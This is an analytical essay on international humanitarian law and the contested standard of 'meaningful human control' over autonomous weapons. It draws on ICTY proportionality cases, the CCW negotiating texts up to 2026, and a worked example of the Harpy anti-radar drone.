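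One incident the committee reviewed shows how much the unresolved questions matter. On 23 April 1999 NATO bombed the state television building in central Belgrade, killing between 10 and 17 people. Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours. The attack is hard to defend if we weigh those deaths against a few hours of lost broadcasting. The committee instead treated the bombing as part of a coordinated attack on Yugoslavia's military communications, which also targeted relay towers and power stations. Assuming the building was a lawful target, the committee concluded that the deaths did not appear "clearly disproportionate".

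This conclusion depends on measuring proportionality over a wide area, a matter the committee had just called unresolved. The comparison is also uneven, because the committee's discussion of the station lists the other targets as part of the military advantage but does not add up the civilians who died at them. Roff and Moyes ran into the same problem of scale when they could not say how large a single attack may be, so the proportionality standard cannot resolve it for meaningful human control.

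The word "clearly" also limits what criminal cases can teach about proportionality. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes an attack a crime only if the expected harm would be "clearly excessive", and the committee took this to mean that only obvious cases lead to criminal responsibility. An acquittal in a close case therefore does not mean that the judges found the attack proportionate.

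The committee recommended against investigating any incident because it judged that in every case either the law was not clear enough or investigators were unlikely to obtain sufficient evidence. It had worked mainly from public documents, and NATO had answered its specific questions in general terms, so the lack of prosecutions is weak evidence about whether the strikes were lawful.

The tribunal's judges made more progress in 2003, when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. According to the digest of case law on the ICTY website, they asked what harm a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected if that person made reasonable use of the available information, not what harm actually followed. The judges also considered two shells that hit a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja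 in 1993. They held that even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers in the crowd, an attack on about 200 spectators, many of them children, would clearly have been excessive.

The Galić test settles whose viewpoint counts, at what moment and with what information, but not how many deaths are too many. In the hypothetical drone strike, a judge would ask whether the operator, whose pictures were an hour old at launch, should have expected civilian vehicles near the tanks. The passengers' deaths would not by themselves prove a violation. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, note that the same limit applies to investigators who examine such attacks afterwards.

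This is still the best evidence in the tribunal's record for the defenders' argument, because a court made part of a general phrase definite without a new treaty. Judges could perhaps do something similar for human control, but only once they had a case. They might rule that the person in control must know the situation at the moment of the strike, not just at launch.

### The 200-metre margin

In one case, the tribunal's judges did use a number, a margin of 200 metres. In August 1995 the Croatian general Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of Operation Storm, an offensive to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces. His artillery shelled Knin and two other towns, and Croatian forces also shelled a fourth, Gračac. In April 2011 the trial judges sentenced him to 24 years in prison, relying heavily on the 200-metre margin.

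The judges used the 200-metre margin to decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets inside the towns or had fired at the towns as a whole. This is a question of distinction, not of whether civilian harm was excessive. The written order could be read either way, so the judges inferred the gunners' aim from where the shells had landed. They accepted that a shell that landed within 200 metres of a military target had been fired at that target, and they treated one that landed farther away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

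SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, reported from the trial judgment that about 40 shells fell near the headquarters of the European monitoring mission in Knin, 300 metres from the nearest military target. A shell that landed there was 100 metres outside the margin, so it counted against Gotovina. Andrew Leslie, an officer who had served with the UN in Knin, testified that landing within 400 metres of the target would be acceptable for a first shot. By his figure, the same shell would be consistent with lawful aim.

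| Margin of error | Shell 300 metres from the nearest target | Shell 700 metres from the nearest target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres (trial judges) | Evidence of an indiscriminate attack | Evidence of an indiscriminate attack |
| 400 metres (Leslie) | Consistent with lawful aim | Evidence of an indiscriminate attack |
| None established (appeals judges) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

None of this required the judges to estimate how many civilians were near the headquarters or how valuable the military target was, which is what proportionality compares. A shell's distance from its target is not enough to show that an attack was disproportionate, since even a direct hit can be disproportionate and a shell that lands 700 metres away may have done so by accident.

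The appeal judges rejected the margin. The ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) sets out the evidence the trial judges had. Harry Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, said that when a gun fired from 14.5 kilometres, factors internal to the gun could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range, and each external factor, such as wind or air temperature, could shift it by another 18 to 60 metres. The artillery chief of the military district that Gotovina commanded gave an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance for a gun at 26 kilometres.

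Konings's figures give very different margins depending on how the errors are combined. If four external factors each cause the largest error and all push the shell the same way, the total is 55 + (4 × 60) = 295 metres. If the errors are independent, the usual method of taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives about 132 metres. Neither figure is 200 metres, and both apply to a gun much closer to its target than the ones that shelled Knin from 25 to 27 kilometres away.

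The ICTY appeals judges held unanimously that the trial judges had derived the margin wrongly. No evidence supported a figure of 200 metres, and the trial judges had applied it to all four towns even though the guns' distances differed by as much as eight kilometres. According to Voudouri's case study, *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, the prosecution defended the margin as a presumption generous to Gotovina and pointed to shells that had landed 700 to 800 metres from any identified target. Three of the five appeals judges were not persuaded. Without a reliable margin, and because military vehicles may have been moving through Knin, they could not rule out that even the most distant shells had been aimed at lawful targets. They reversed the finding of unlawful shelling, and the tribunal acquitted both defendants.

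The appeals judges did not replace the 200-metre figure with another. They also declined to say whether an army could lawfully use weapons with a given range of error in given circumstances, which is what an army would most like to know.

Proportionality played a small part. The trial judges had found that shelling places where the Krajina Serb leader Milan Martić might be, including his apartment in the middle of Knin, put civilians at excessive risk. The appeals majority gave this finding little weight because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage and had made no findings on the resulting damage or casualties. The objection about missing casualty findings fits awkwardly with the Galić test, which depends on expected harm, although actual harm can be evidence of what a commander should have foreseen.

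Gotovina's case is therefore evidence against leaving technical thresholds to judges. The judges had to work out the guns' accuracy 16 years after the attack from three witnesses' estimates. Engineers could have measured it on a firing range beforehand, and they could also measure how often an autonomous munition misidentifies a lorry as a tank.

### How far experts agree

Armies might understand "excessive" well enough without help from courts. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested this experimentally in *Unreliable Protection* (2020). They asked how many civilians an army may kill as a side effect of attacking a legitimate military target. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of them is a researcher, they surveyed 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 military officers, and a group of laypeople.

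The researchers judged the answers by three criteria: whether experts agreed with one another, whether their answers responded to relevant factors, and whether they resisted bias. Unlike the laypeople, the academics and the officers responded well to relevant factors, but neither group of experts reached reasonable agreement.

These two results are compatible. Suppose one officer would accept at most two civilian deaths to destroy a minor target and six to destroy a major one, while another would accept 20 and 60. Both triple the number for the more important target, so both respond to military advantage in the same way. Yet if an attack on the major target would probably kill ten civilians, the first officer would forbid it and the second would allow it.

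Trained people can therefore use the word "excessive" to identify the right considerations and whether each counts for or against an attack, but it does not give them a common threshold. A defender of meaningful human control who cites proportionality as a precedent can fairly claim that "meaningful" can provide the same guidance, but cannot promise that decades of use will produce the thresholds an engineer needs.

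Three of the researchers went further in a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, arguing that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance at all. They proposed approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. On this view, armies should worry less about defining the limit and more about whom they put in command. That would give armies a reason to keep a person in the decision, because a target profile cannot have good character.

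The experiment probably understates how consistent armies are in practice, because a survey records what individuals think, while a commander also has orders, a legal adviser and superiors. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for planned strikes expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The threshold determined who had to decide, not whether a strike was lawful, much as Directive 3000.09 uses reviews to settle what counts as "appropriate". Such a procedure can make one army's decisions more consistent, but another army may choose a different number, so it does not give the proportionality standard a shared international meaning.

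### Crootof's floor

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) defends vagueness in a more qualified way. She argues that an imprecise standard has benefits when states are trying to regulate a new technology by consensus, an advantage that negotiators in Geneva have also sought. But she wants to limit how loosely anyone may interpret it, using an "interpretive floor" made up of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions. In her view, meaningful human control may add to these rules, but nobody should read it in a way that conflicts with them or weakens the protection they give.

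Suppose a government decided that control is meaningful only if a pilot watches the target until impact, and this requirement forced its aircraft to use a less accurate bomb in a town. More people in nearby houses would probably die. Crootof's floor excludes this interpretation because the duty of precaution requires attackers to choose means that limit civilian harm. The floor also rules out the argument that an indiscriminate attack is acceptable because an officer thought carefully before ordering it.

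This is a good answer to the fear that a vague new phrase will displace older and better rules. It is a weaker answer to the charge of vagueness, because the floor itself contains the vague words "excessive" and "feasible". It also leaves open how much control the standard requires above the floor. If states never agree to require more than the floor, the critics who call the standard redundant will be right.

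The standard adds something to existing law only if it sometimes prohibits an attack that the law allows. Suppose the bus in the invented strike had never arrived and the munition had destroyed only the tank. The strike might then have been lawful, provided the operator had good grounds to expect no civilians. It would still fail Sharkey's definition, because nobody considered that particular tank. Crootof's floor permits Sharkey's definition, since the definition protects civilians at least as well as existing law does, but the floor gives no reason to adopt it. That reason has to come from the moral argument for human control.

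### Who would do the courts' work

A commander judges proportionality shortly before an attack, with the help of training, manuals and often a lawyer. A standard of human control must also guide the person who writes a munition's target profile, perhaps ten years earlier and without knowing where the army will use the weapon.

Few courts are likely to help clarify the standard. The Yugoslavia tribunal closed at the end of 2017. The International Criminal Court can try someone for a clearly excessive attack, but its statute contains no crime of using a weapon without meaningful human control. Many failures of control would go unnoticed, because nobody has a reason to bring a case when a poorly supervised weapon happens to hit the right target.

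The law also has precedents for "control" itself. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) notes that several bodies of law already use control as a threshold for liability or as the basis of a duty to prevent harm. *Command Responsibility* (2021), an article in a national security law journal, proposes the doctrine of that name as a model. The doctrine makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to act. International judges have given "effective control" a fairly definite meaning, the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime.

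This doctrine usefully separates ability from knowledge in the drone strike. The operator could have called off the munition but didn't know about the bus. A similar standard for weapons would have to require both an abort command and some way for the operator to learn when to use it. The doctrine otherwise fits weapons imperfectly, because it depends on a subordinate's crime, which a machine cannot commit, and because nobody can punish a munition.

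States must review a weapon under Article 36 of the Protocol before they adopt it, which partly answers the objection that judges would rule too late. But the reviewers work for the government that wants the weapon, and governments rarely publish their reasons, so a decision in one country can't become a precedent in another. Reviewers also apply existing law, so they can't reject a weapon for lack of meaningful human control unless their government has already accepted that standard. Reviews would be much more like case law if governments published summaries, even with technical secrets removed.

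Military manuals reach the people who launch weapons. A manual could forbid crews from relying on pictures more than 30 minutes old when they strike near a town, which would settle one question that every definition left open about the drone strike. Governments can rewrite their manuals at any time, and some will write lax ones, but outsiders can at least compare the published ones.

Technical standards look more promising for the engineer's questions, and civil aviation is an encouraging example. Aviation rules require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", a phrase no more exact than "excessive". In their guidance, regulators interpret this as about one in a billion per flight hour and explain how they reached the figure. Past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with some 10 per cent due to failures in the aircraft's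 systems. They assumed that each aircraft had roughly 100 possible failures of that kind, which gives 0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100, or one in a billion. The assumption of 100 failures is arbitrary, but anyone can see where it enters the calculation, unlike any assumptions behind the 200-metre margin.

Arms makers have no comparable system. An aviation regulator can refuse to certify an airliner, and investigators publish what they learn from crashes. A defence ministry is both the weapon's customer and its regulator, and it usually keeps its failures secret. Enemies also try to deceive sensors, so a low error rate in tests may not last in battle. A committee of engineers would also need a baseline for acceptable mistakes. An obvious candidate is how often human crews attack the wrong target, but armies keep few reliable records of this.

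These obstacles are practical, and governments could reduce some of them by sharing test methods and reporting failures. But a technical committee cannot decide whether a person must judge each target or only the launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini would derive the standard's content from the reasons for having it, which are compliance with the law of war, accountability and human dignity. This is Hart's advice to decide unclear cases by the purpose of the rule, but here the purposes can conflict. A reliable munition with a named operator may satisfy the first two without anyone having considered the person it kills. Practice never had to settle such a basic question about proportionality, because states had already written into the treaty what commanders must compare.

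## The Geneva negotiating text and the use of deliberate ambiguity

The governments negotiating in Geneva could specify in writing whether a person must judge each target or only the launch. Since 2019 they have mostly preferred constructive ambiguity, using words that each side can interpret in its own way. This differs from ordinary vagueness, which may be accidental or unavoidable, because the drafters chose it.

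### Resolution 242 and three tests

The best-known example is Resolution 242, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in November 1967, five months after Israel captured land from Egypt, Jordan and Syria. It calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". A rival draft from India, Mali and Nigeria contained the phrase "all the territories". The adopted sentence has neither "all" nor "the", so Israel could read it as permission to keep some of the land. Arab governments read it as requiring a complete withdrawal, and could cite the French version, whose "des territoires" can also mean "from the territories".

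We can judge such wording by whether it brought in parties who would otherwise have stayed out, whether their readings of it then converged, and whether it survived in the operative text, the part of a document that sets out what the parties are to do.

Resolution 242 passes the test of entry, since Washington and Moscow both voted for it and Egypt, Jordan and Israel all accepted it. It fails the test of convergence, because governments and lawyers still argue about the missing article. It passes the test of survival, because the phrase has stayed in place and the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel cites the resolution. The open wording gave the two governments a starting point, but to get Israeli forces out of the Sinai they had to name a boundary in the treaty, which the resolution had avoided doing.

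### From "interaction" to "control"

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of them, "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons is lawful, and its quality and extent should depend on factors such as the operational context. The principles use the word "control" only in the standard military phrase "command and control". The term "human-machine interaction" is broad enough to include switching a weapon on and walking away, so this principle added very little to the duty to obey the law.

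In 2024 the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, Robert in den Bosch, began working from a "rolling text", a draft that he revised after each round of talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited autonomous weapons that lacked context-appropriate human control. States could have disagreed about what "context-appropriate" meant, but a state whose interpretation was rejected would have had to give up the weapon.

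By May 2025 the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined the campaigners' word, "control", with the one the Americans prefer, "judgement". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair then asked governments whether the term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. He also asked which contextual factors should decide how much of it is necessary, and when. These questions come close to the issue of whether the standard concerns the launch or the strike, so the delegations had agreed to work with a phrase before they had agreed on its meaning. They were still disputing the term that September, although 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, as Reaching Critical Will reported.

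The next version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dates from December. Its preface describes the consensus on it as provisional, on the understanding that nothing is agreed until everything is. Its prohibitions cover weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of lawful use, but no longer weapons that simply lack human control. Instead, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include these five:

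- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible for its use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
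- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or deactivate itself.
- Its users keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects".

The operator of the tank-hunting munition in the hypothetical drone strike could claim to have met every requirement on the list. Only the word "adequately" allows the objection that nobody anticipated the bus.

The last measure contains an ambiguity that may not have been deliberate. It refers to "military objects", while the usual term in humanitarian law is military "objectives". The ICRC cites the clause as an earlier version of the limit it wants, which would restrict targets to objects that are military objectives by nature. But "military objects" could also describe a hotel while troops are sleeping in it.

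### "Good faith human judgement and care"

Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that observers who discussed the December text with the chair in January 2026 were cautiously optimistic. At the March session, however, the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States argued that existing law doesn't require the standards other delegations wanted and that such standards could unnecessarily restrict legitimate military capabilities.

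"Care" recalls an existing duty, because the rules on precautions require armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. "Good faith" is harder to match to existing law, because an honest but careless commander can fail the reasonableness test that the Yugoslavia tribunal applied to Galić. If "care" is meant to include reasonableness, the American phrase repeats the law. Otherwise, it sets a lower standard than the law does.

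On either reading, the phrase applies to the person who decides, not to what the weapon does afterwards. The American directive at least also requires weapons to keep to the time and area their users intend. The operator of the tank-hunting munition, who planned the launch honestly and looked at recent pictures, would probably meet the proposed wording.

The proposal made the disagreement plain. Analysts from a Singapore research school who took part in the session concluded that states were still divided over the role of human judgement and control, which they blamed on geopolitical tension and the interests of defence industries (RSIS, 2026). Belgium worried instead that delegations would reach agreement by deleting whatever anyone disliked, and warned against a "consensus spree" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

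### The position of one adjective

In August the chair suggested changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". A separate paragraph dealt with the context that people should take into account.

In the old order, "human" can modify both nouns, so the control has to be human. In the new order, it modifies only "judgement". "Control" could then include a software boundary that keeps a munition inside its search area, or an army's rules for buying and testing weapons.

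A United Nations transcript of the debate in the last week records delegations' reactions to the change. Israel welcomed it, arguing that the old order could make people think of continuous human control over a working system, whereas judgement could take place in design, mission planning and activation. Britain also welcomed it. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful conduct may require, and that the critical thing is for humans to make the legal judgements. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Canada also preferred the old order, and would accept the new one only if the text kept a passage about people determining how much control is necessary.

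Greece and Britain thus accepted the same four words for nearly opposite reasons, as constructive ambiguity is meant to allow. Campaigners saw the risk in this ambiguity, and Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended in its statement to the session that "human" be linked to both nouns.

The delegations also argued about how long control must last. One proposal, apparently from Ireland, would have required people to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The objection goes too far, because people can keep the ability to intervene without intervening constantly. Still, a Brimstone missile searching a valley would not have met a strict reading of the proposal, since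 nobody can recall it.

The ICRC's position was closer to Singapore's than one might expect. It told the session that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It noted that Switzerland, Ireland, France and others had made similar points. Several of those who want strong rules had therefore asked for much less than Sharkey's definition requires, and did not call for someone to guide the weapon all the way to the target.

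### What the last week removed

On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half of the session left, the chair circulated a revised draft. That evening he moved the control paragraphs from public debate to informal talks. On Friday he proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially doing so. The Group adopted its report by consensus early on Saturday morning, though the official date of adoption was Friday.

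The main losses were these:

- **A paragraph against making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully.** The chair explained, in a United Nations transcript, that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He therefore removed the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted this.
- **References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.** The July draft had required these qualities in the operation of the weapons. Some delegations objected that certain terms in this part of the text had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law, and the chair tried to keep them by adding explanations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version omits all four qualities.
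- **References to design and development.** This matters to engineers, because a rule that covers only use reaches them indirectly, if at all.
- **The reference to ethical considerations.** It had been the text's clearest link to the moral argument for human control.

The deleted paragraph on manufacture shows the limits of constructive ambiguity. The technique depends on finding a word that each side can interpret in its own way, and English has no such word between "shall" and "should".

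The scope of the law that the weapons must comply with also changed. Human Rights Watch says that the final version narrows it from all international law to humanitarian law, but the chair described it more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict". If the text uses his exact wording, this phrase is also open to interpretation. Israel had wanted to mention only humanitarian law, while Bangladesh had wanted to include human rights obligations and the law of state responsibility, and each can claim that the phrase covers what it wanted.

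In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week. He summarised the paragraphs as requiring control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, specifying how people exercise them, and setting out relevant measures. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which at one point gives the requirement as "controlling human judgment". This is evidently an error for "control and human judgment", which appears correctly later in the same sentence.

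| Version | Human role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "Human-machine interaction" | Should ensure lawful use |
| Rolling text, November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control | Weapons without it prohibited |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Needed for lawful use, with five measures that states should take |
| American proposal, March 2026 | "Good faith human judgement and care" | Other delegations did not take it up |
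| Chair's suggestion, August 2026 | "Control and human judgement" | Context moves to a separate paragraph |
| Adopted report, September 2026, as the chair summarised it | "Control and human judgement" | Required for compliance with the law, in a non-binding report |

Whether the language of control has survived the negotiations depends on the starting point. Since 2019, "control" has replaced "interaction", and the text now requires it, although the United States still opposed the word in March 2026. Since November 2024, however, the text has dropped the prohibition that would have given the control requirement force. The chair's summary omits "context-appropriate", the adjective meant to make agreement possible, and "meaningful" appears in neither the summary nor the December draft. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event during the final session whose title included "the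 Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### Türkiye, Austria and the campaigners on the same words

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye made a statement for the record, preserved in a United Nations transcript. It said that references to control and human judgement do not create new legal standards and should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood each "must" in the text as restating only the existing duties that bind the particular state. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also said that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, and called the qualifiers in the report's recommendations "essential for us to join consensus".

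Russia went further at the preparatory meeting. It called human control an important element in ensuring that these weapons comply with the law, but said states should decide for themselves which forms and methods of control to use. Austria drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same report. It said that humans "must always remain in control" and that many different national interpretations would risk undermining the law. Austria therefore wanted the agreed elements to be the basis for negotiating a protocol.

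Campaigners have described the text in their own words. Human Rights Watch writes that it affirms the need for "human control and judgment", which puts "human" back before "control", where the organisation had asked delegates to put it. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, complained to Reuters that the text had been substantially diluted in the last hours (The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*). But Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), a Swiss news report, also has her saying that the text reaffirms the need for substantial human control over these weapons, which she calls the decisive point.

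The readings are closer than these statements suggest. Türkiye's denial that the text requires constant direct control contradicts almost nobody who took part in the final debate, and certainly not the ICRC. The ICRC also agrees that control over a weapon's effects is not a new rule or standard, since it follows from existing humanitarian law. The readings have converged on this point, which the Dutch, British and American governments could have accepted years ago, but campaigners and their allies have moved some way towards those governments.

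Participants still disagree about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC told the Group that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, although the details will vary. Canada said that they are neither existing nor cumulative obligations, and that states should choose among them according to circumstances. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "include inter alia" and "can limit" might make the safeguards optional.

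Suppose a state builds a loitering munition that stays inside a small, fixed area but has no time limit. It would fail under the ICRC's approach, which requires that users be able to limit how long it operates. Canada's approach would let a government decide that the small area makes up for the missing time limit. Neither would rule out a two-week limit in principle, because the measures contain no figures. The ICRC acknowledged this and argued that the measures were therefore already too general to dilute further.

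So governments have only partly converged. They now agree more closely about what control does not require, but they still disagree about what a weapon must have, which is mostly what an engineer needs to know.

### A mandate to "develop"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. The conference instead gave the Group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. InfoCom's Greek report *ΟΗΕ* (2026) describes negotiators spending hours that night on a few words, after Russia's procedural objections had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

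One of the disputed words was "negotiate". The conference president said that some delegations objected to it and the parties settled on "develop" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate" in describing the mandate to reporters and insisted that the way to a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", according to Anews.

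The verb "elaborate" has a discouraging history here. The 2021 Review Conference also failed to agree on negotiations, and told the Group to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures over ten days the following year, a mandate Human Rights Watch called vague. The new mandate is stronger because it specifies an instrument, allows two years and requires a recommendation on legal force. But the parties have again used an ambiguous verb to get past a disagreement, this time over whether they are making law at all. Governments that want a treaty can call the next two years a negotiation, and those that oppose one can take part without having agreed to negotiate.

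The ambiguity has helped bring states into agreement, at least on paper. The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye joined the consensus in September, and the parties reached another in November. These four states would very probably have blocked clearer wording, given that the United States rejected "human control" in March and Türkiye insisted on its qualifiers. However, they have agreed only to a non-binding report and a promise to keep working, neither of which obliges them to change any weapon. Resolution 242 was hardly more precise, but it did commit the Security Council to the principle of Israeli withdrawal.

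Votes in the UN General Assembly show how many states would agree without such inducements. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution.

- In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, which led to his report of 2024.
- In December 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that arranged further consultations in New York.
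- In December 2025 it was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, which had voted in favour the two previous years, voted against.
- In autumn 2026, according to the ICRC's statement in Anews, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, calling for the negotiation of an instrument.

These resolutions are not binding, and a government gives up little by voting for one. The number of states that support moving to negotiations may be a better measure of commitment. Human Rights Watch counted 76 by September 2026, and 70 of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. In 2021 it had counted 40 countries in favour of new law to ban and restrict these weapons. The two counts measure slightly different things, but support has clearly grown.

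### Whether to wait for everyone

Scholars disagree about whether ambiguity has helped. Amoroso and Tamburrini think it can be constructive, because an undefined phrase can bridge opposing positions. Anna-Katharina Ferl is more suspicious in *Imagining Meaningful Human Control* (2023), a study of how participants in the debate picture control. If each government can interpret the phrase in its own way, it can endorse human control while doing very little. China may be an example. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China's approach preserves "a rhetorical commitment to human control" while leaving ample room for interpretation.

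The last week of the Geneva talks offers some support for the bridging view. Greece and Britain could not have accepted the same paragraph if it had stated whether all control must be human. The wording also did not deceive anyone, since Israel, Türkiye and Russia publicly explained what they took it to mean or what they wanted from it. If the chair had insisted on a precise phrase, the talks would probably have produced no report, and the governments that now do little would still have done little.

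That defence assumes that the only alternative was a precise text with everyone's consent. But willing states left the consensus forum and negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions among themselves. About 100 countries want binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, and InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers think states should prepare for a process outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated that way could specify whether a person must judge each target, because states that objected would not have to sign it. However, the United States, Russia and Israel, whose weapons it would most need to cover, would not join, at least at first.

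Ferl's worry is therefore most serious as a worry about delay. An ambiguous phrase does no harm to a government that was never going to accept a limit, but it can keep other governments waiting for that government to sign. The Group has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and now has until 2028. If it then recommends another non-binding text, the states willing to accept a limit will have spent eleven years on wording they needed only to accommodate the others.

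Governments could find out sooner whether the waiting is worthwhile. During the final session, UNIDIR held four workshops (listed in UNODA's programme) where delegates discussed legal questions about invented but realistic uses of autonomous weapons. Over the next two years, governments could state in writing, for each such scenario, whether the weapon was under control and which fact decided it. Two delegations that had accepted "control and human judgement" for opposite reasons would then have to disagree about a particular strike.

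## An anti-radar drone under existing humanitarian law

Türkiye insisted in Geneva that references to human control create no new legal standards. If so, a commander should already be able to work out from existing humanitarian law how to use an autonomous weapon. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that hunts radars, is a favourable test case for that view because a military radar is a military objective by nature and reveals its position whenever it transmits.

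### How the Harpy finds a radar

A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship. The drone flies to its search area and circles there while its seeker, a radio receiver, scans for radar transmissions. When the seeker picks up a signal of the right kind, the drone dives into the source. Its manufacturer, IAI (2025), calls it "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. This is useful against air defences, whose crews often move their radars and keep them off until aircraft approach.

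The longer the drone can search, the older the commander's information can become. Published figures for its endurance and range differ, perhaps because they describe different versions. Palladyne AI, a company that also markets the drone, gives an endurance of up to nine hours. ArmsNet, an unofficial weapons database, lists a range of 500 kilometres, while *IAI Harpy*, a page on a military reference site, lists 200 kilometres and an endurance of two hours. At the page's listed top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, a 200-kilometre flight takes about 65 minutes. That would leave a two-hour drone less than an hour to search, and a nine-hour drone nearly eight.

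Suppose a commander has the nine-hour version of the Harpy, receives no pictures from it and cannot recall it. At noon, one Harpy starts searching a 30-by-30-kilometre square for up to six hours, to protect an air raid planned for one o'clock. The enemy's mobile radar is in open country, 12 kilometres from a town that has a hospital and lies inside the square. At two o'clock the enemy drives the radar into the hospital's car park. At three the radar starts transmitting, and the Harpy destroys it and kills patients in the nearest ward.

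The enemy broke the law if it used the hospital as a shield. But under Additional Protocol I, such a breach does not release the attacker from its duties towards civilians.

### The commander's duties, from distinction to review

The rule of distinction poses little difficulty here, because the radar is still a military objective in the car park and the commander directed the attack at radars. The ICRC position paper adds that it is indiscriminate to activate an autonomous weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. The commander must therefore know whether the seeker could mistake an airport's radar for a military one, and whether the enemy could lure the drone with a false signal. Most definitions of human control require the same understanding of the weapon, so the charge that the standard is redundant is correct on this point.

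Proportionality is harder to judge. A mobile radar can drive 12 kilometres in half an hour, so the commander could foresee that it might end up in the town. But the law is unclear on how to count harm that is foreseeable but unlikely. Suppose the commander's staff estimate a 5 per cent chance of a strike beside the hospital, which would kill about 40 people, and expect no deaths anywhere else. The expected number of deaths is then 0.05 × 40 = 2. Many officers might accept two deaths to destroy an important radar, but far fewer would accept 40.

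The treaty forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" excessive harm, which can be read as meaning the average harm across the possible strikes. The ICRC instead requires every possible strike to be lawful, so the commander would have to redraw the square to leave out the town. A government that uses the average could launch as planned and claim to have obeyed the same rule.

The military advantage can also change during the search. The ICRC discusses a very similar case, where an army sends loitering weapons against radars as part of a larger air attack on an air-defence system. It accepts that the army may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack, provided that the attack is a finite event with defined limits. Destroying the radar at noon might protect 30 aircraft, but by three o'clock those aircraft have returned to base and the strike gains much less. A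 control standard could require the search to end when the raid ends.

The commander must also do everything feasible to verify the target and assess the danger to civilians. The seeker can help verify that the source is a radar, but it cannot detect the patients next door. The ICRC says a weapon's technical features do not fulfil the duty of precaution on their own, and attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. The Harpy's ability to search for radars whose location is uncertain is a selling point, but it complicates this duty because a commander who knows less about where the radar is has to assess more places.

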